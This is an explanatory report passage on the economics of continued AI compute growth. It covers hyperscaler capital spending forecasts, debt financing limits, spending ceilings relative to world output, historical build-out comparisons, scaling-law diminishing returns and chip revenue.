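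For growth until 2100, the short life of satellites matters more than their price. If each lasted five years, launching 100 gigawatts a year would sustain a fleet of only 500 gigawatts, because every later launch would just replace worn-out satellites. On the path with ordinary chips, AI would need that much by about 2050, two or three years after efficiency stalls. Maintaining the fleet would take 10,000 launches a year, each carrying 100 tonnes. If the old satellites burned up on reentry, they would put a million tonnes of material into the upper atmosphere every year, dozens of times as much as meteors do.

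Factories on the Moon or in orbit might one day build satellites without launching them from Earth, so that launch costs and the Earth's climate would no longer limit growth. But if computers became no more efficient than ordinary chips allow, those of 2100 would need solar panels with about 90 times the surface area of the Earth.

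## Whether the spending can keep growing

Most of the money spent on AI goes into chips and the buildings that house them, and a small part goes to electricity. The boom can continue only while companies and their lenders keep putting much more into chips and buildings every year.

### What companies are spending

Five American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them "hyperscalers" because of the size of their data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital expenditure by such companies rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and forecasts a further 87% increase to $777 billion in 2026. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

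In November 2026, JPMorgan's strategists predicted that AI spending would almost double in 2027 but barely grow from quarter to quarter by early 2028, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026). They expect 151 gigawatts of new data centres to cost $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as their forecast for 2027 alone, which implies no lasting growth after that year.

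In September, 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected AI capital spending by hyperscale cloud companies to grow just over 50% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a higher total from the research firm TrendForce, partly because TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies. UBS was more cautious in July, according to a Reuters story relayed in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

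SemiAnalysis made the most pessimistic revision. In November it cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators by 28% for 2028 and by 40% for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The cuts lower the implied growth between those years from about 21% a year to 10%.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | Later years |
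| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | over $1.5 trillion | |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capital expenditure | $1.4 trillion | $7 trillion in total for 2027 to 2031 |
| Goldman Sachs | Five hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion | |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers, average forecast | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion in 2030 |
| UBS | Hyperscalers | about $840 billion | about $890 billion in 2028 |
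| SemiAnalysis | AI accelerators only | | $758 billion in 2028, $923 billion in 2030 |

Analysts have recently underestimated AI spending. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's chart may be flat after 2027 only because few analysts make careful estimates that far ahead. The SemiAnalysis cut is harder to dismiss because it responds to events that had already happened. The recurring revenue of leading AI developers grew more slowly in the third quarter, and investors became less willing to fund data centres without a hyperscaler behind them.

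If spending levels off in 2028, computing power will keep growing. The same money would buy 32% to 49% more compute each year, so the capacity added each year would grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Growth in total capacity would slow more gradually. If added capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and 40% a year after that, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029.

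### What borrowing changes

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. From 2023 to early 2026 that cash flow grew about 23% a year, while capital expenditure grew about 70%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Oracle's capital expenditure had already overtaken its cash flow by mid-2026, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The date for the whole group shifts by about a quarter depending on which years the calculation includes.

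Capital spending can quickly use up a company's spare cash. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but it had only $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

Hyperscalers have turned to outside money. They sold $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout*. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports.

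A company that borrows to invest in AI owes interest and repayments on fixed dates, whatever AI earns, while one that invests its own cash can wait as long as it likes for returns. Unlike shareholders, lenders get no more than the agreed interest however well AI does, so they care mostly about what happens if it disappoints. Chips make poor security for a long loan because their useful life can easily end before a ten-year bond is due.

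Profits are a poor early warning of this. When a company buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it pays the cash at once, but its reported profit falls by only $20 billion a year. All five hyperscalers are still profitable, but much of the cost of the boom has yet to be deducted from their profits.

Borrowing could prolong the boom, but probably not for long. In August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). If capital expenditure and operating cash flow were both about $780 billion in 2026 and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year, respectively, the gap between them would be about $360 billion in 2027 and almost $1.1 trillion in 2028. Borrowing to cover it would use up the $1.7 trillion early in 2029, or sooner if the companies also paid dividends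 and bought back shares.

Other borrowers would feel the effects before then. JPMorgan found that AI companies' debt in 2026 equalled 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*. AI companies and the government borrow from many of the same investors, so heavy AI borrowing could also raise the interest rates that taxpayers pay on government debt and home buyers pay on mortgages.

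An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Goldman Sachs had earlier judged that equipment shortages or investors' willingness to fund them would limit the hyperscalers before their cash flow or balance sheets did. But the more companies depend on outside money, the more their plans depend on that willingness, which SemiAnalysis says has weakened.

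### How soon spending would reach a ceiling

Even with borrowing, spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will equal 0.9% of world output in 2026, 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. Investment across the whole industry is close to the 1% share that Cotra allowed for a single training run, though her figure was a share of the largest national economy, not of world output.

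If spending starts at 1% of output and grows 50% a year while the economy grows 3%, its share rises by a factor of

1.50 / 1.03 = 1.46

each year. The share reaches 10% when 1.46^t = 10, which takes about six years. The next table does the same for other growth rates.

| Growth in spending | Years until 3% of output | Years until 10% of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% a year, the hyperscalers' recent trend | 2 | 5 |
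| 50% a year, about what Goldman Sachs expects for 2027 | 3 | 6 |
| 25% a year, what UBS expects for 2027 | 6 | 12 |
| 10% a year, what SemiAnalysis expects for 2028 to 2030 | 17 | 35 |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so spending 10% of output on compute would take up more than a third of all investment. Companies would have to build far fewer homes, roads and ordinary factories, or people would have to consume less.

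Investors would also want their money back. To justify spending 10% of world output every year, AI would have to bring in more than that, or over $12 trillion a year in today's economy. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI would have to do work worth about a quarter of all wages or create the same value in some new way. Otherwise, spending would stop well short of 10%. With AI that productive, the economy might well grow faster than 3%, as optimists about automation expect.

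The exact level of the spending ceiling matters little for 2100. A ceiling of 10% allows 3.3 times as much spending as one of 3%, which is less than two doublings, or about three and a half years of growth at the pace of Moore's law. Once spending reaches the ceiling, almost all further growth in compute has to come from chips that do more computation per dollar.

### Railways, Apollo and war

AI spending is large by historical standards, though not unprecedented. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* cites a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capital expenditure will be about 3% of American output from 2027 to 2029. Slok compares this with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and the housing boom that followed. The table adds a few older cases.

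| Programme | Peak share of national output |
| --- | --- |
| NASA's whole budget during Apollo, 1966 | about 0.7% |
| American telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 | 1.8% |
| American housing, 2005 | 6.6% |
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% |
| American military spending, 1944 | about 40% |

Estimates of peak spending on past build-outs depend on what is counted. Goldman Sachs puts earlier technology build-outs at 2% to 5% of output. It has also calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms boom, which is over 2% of American output and nearly twice Slok's figure for the same boom. All of these figures are shares of one country's output, and spending 10% of the world's output on one technology in peacetime would be unprecedented.

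AI investment stands out more for its speed. Vanguard finds that its share of output has generally risen faster than in four earlier investment cycles. The share of American output spent on data centres, computers and networks doubled to 1.4% by early 2026.

The earlier programmes stayed near their peaks only briefly, which should worry anyone counting on this money until 2100. American military spending fell below 10% of output within three years of 1944. NASA's share had dropped by more than half by 1973, because the United States had reached the Moon and had no equally urgent reason to go on. Telecoms investment collapsed after 2000 and pushed the country into a mild recession.

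Railway track lasts for decades, so once a country has its main lines, it can cut spending and keep the trains running. AI chips become obsolete within several years, so a society that wants to keep its computing power has to keep buying them. This makes compute more like medicine, which people pay for every year. American health spending has risen from about 5% of output in 1960 to about 18%, so spending can take up a large share of output for generations if people keep valuing what they get. But a glut of chips leaves much less of lasting use than a glut of track or optical fibre.

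### Diminishing returns

Whether people keep paying depends on what more compute earns. Developers have found that a model's error falls in a regular way as they train it with more compute. The error, which they call loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In the usual form of this scaling law,

L = E + K × C^(-κ)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, K is a constant and E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses an exponent κ of 0.063. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks very slowly.

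| Compute multiplied by | Loss above the floor that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 96% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 60,000 | 50% |
| 10^11, Moore's-law growth until 2100 | 20% |

The largest training run of 2025 probably cost about $500 million. Halving the loss above the floor would take 60,000 times as much compute, which would cost $30 trillion at 2025 prices, about a quarter of world output. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the larger run will cost $500 million in about 2065.

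Lu concludes that progress requires repeated doublings of efficiency. A developer that used the same amount of energy every year would take ten years to cut the loss above the floor by a quarter if efficiency doubled every two years, and almost ninety years if efficiency never improved.

But a small drop in loss can be worth a lot of money. A model that predicts text slightly better may write a program that works where its predecessor's nearly worked, and customers pay little for a program that nearly works. The scaling law also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now improve models further by training them on their attempts to solve problems and by using more computation for each answer, and researchers haven't agreed on a formula for how much these methods help. The law is good evidence that improving models through scale alone gets expensive, but it doesn't predict what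 customers will pay for the improvement.

### What a chip can earn

Revenue has so far grown much faster than compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year while leading developers' compute has tripled. He expected Anthropic to end 2026 with $100 billion to $150 billion in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the company was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in 2023.

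This can't go on for long either. Another tenfold rise would bring Anthropic's revenue to $1 trillion or more by the end of 2027, and two more would take it to about the size of the world economy. Revenue can outgrow compute only if developers keep a larger share of it as profit, use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, or charge more for each hour of computing. Neither share can exceed 100%. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on its newest models already exceeds 80%, so most of any further gain would have to come from higher prices for compute.

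He argues that compute could become much more expensive. If one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, then at current salaries the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about fifteen times the spot price. At that rent, a $30,000 chip would pay for itself in six or seven weeks, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow money and build more computing capacity.

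That price may be fair for the first such chip, but it can't hold for all of them. By the end of 2026 the world will have bought AI chips equivalent to about 53 million H100s, more than the number of professional programmers. If each H100 equivalent earned $250,000 a year, the total would be $13 trillion, over a quarter of all wages. After two more years of growth at the boom's pace, the chips would earn more than all the world's workers combined. Patel replies that a larger workforce doesn't lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and invent new things to do, though he grants that so large and sudden a supply of workers might be an exception. It probably would be, because new workers need tools, materials and customers, and those can't multiply 2.5-fold every year.

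Compute is scarce for now. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is largely sold out through 2027. Its prices for older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, although old hardware normally gets cheaper. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip per hour.

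Those prices show that AI companies want chips badly. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the economy is getting its money's worth, because many of the buyers are spending investors' money. Goldman Sachs reported in June that 54% of companies had discussed AI and productivity on their latest earnings calls, but only 11% gave a figure for any specific use and 2% for the effect on profits, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Workers estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 2.2% in total, up from 1.6% a year earlier. These figures are small compared with the amount being spent, but they don't prove that AI is a poor investment, because new technologies often take years to show up in profits.

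The revenue that hyperscalers need is also rising. Goldman Sachs calculated in September that they would have to earn about $300 billion a year from AI over the next few years to break even on spending of $1.2 trillion. At $300 billion a year, that would take four years, so the calculation seems to cover only 2027's spending. If the companies spend that much every year and the hardware earns revenue for four years, they will soon need $1.2 trillion a year, before paying for electricity and staff. They could reach that without AI doing most of the world's work, but they would need several more companies with revenue like Anthropic's, and the money an AI developer pays a cloud company could be counted only once.

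### When better algorithms save compute

Customers want answers, programs and designs, not FLOP. If a better algorithm produces the same answer with a third of the compute, a company can buy fewer chips or ask for more answers. Whether spending on chips rises or falls depends on how strongly demand for answers responds to their price.

Suppose the price of a task and the compute it needs both fall to a third of what they were. If customers then order twice as many tasks, total compute falls by a third. If they order three times as many, it stays the same, and if they order six times as many, it doubles. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this kind of increase in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

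So far, demand for AI computing power has grown as AI has become cheaper, as Jevons would have expected. Lu cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of reaching GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Companies bought far more AI chips over those years. In January 2025 investors cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day because DeepSeek had trained a strong model so cheaply, but the hyperscalers still raised their capital expenditure by 73% that year. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output still seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

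Demand responded this strongly because better algorithms made old tasks cheaper and also made new ones possible, such as having an AI work on a program for hours. These new tasks use far more compute than answering a question. Companies could also use spare chips to train the next model.

Cheaper production doesn't always work this way. Farms became much more productive in the twentieth century, but people can eat only so much, and food's share of spending in rich countries fell. Demand for any single AI task will probably level off too. For compute to keep growing as algorithms improve, people have to keep finding new tasks that are worth more than the cost of the chips they use.

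Better algorithms can also hurt the companies that pay for the chips. When one developer finds a method that saves two thirds of its compute, its rivals soon adopt it, and competition leads them to pass the saving on to customers. When Goldman Sachs's June report came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to compete with each other, which leaves less money for data centres.

Algorithms can't keep improving at their recent pace forever either. If they kept tripling what each operation achieves every year until 2100, one operation would do the work of about 10^35 today. Progress will slow long before that, and developers will then have to improve results mainly by using more compute. Unless chips get cheaper, each further 14% cut in the loss above the floor will raise the price tenfold.
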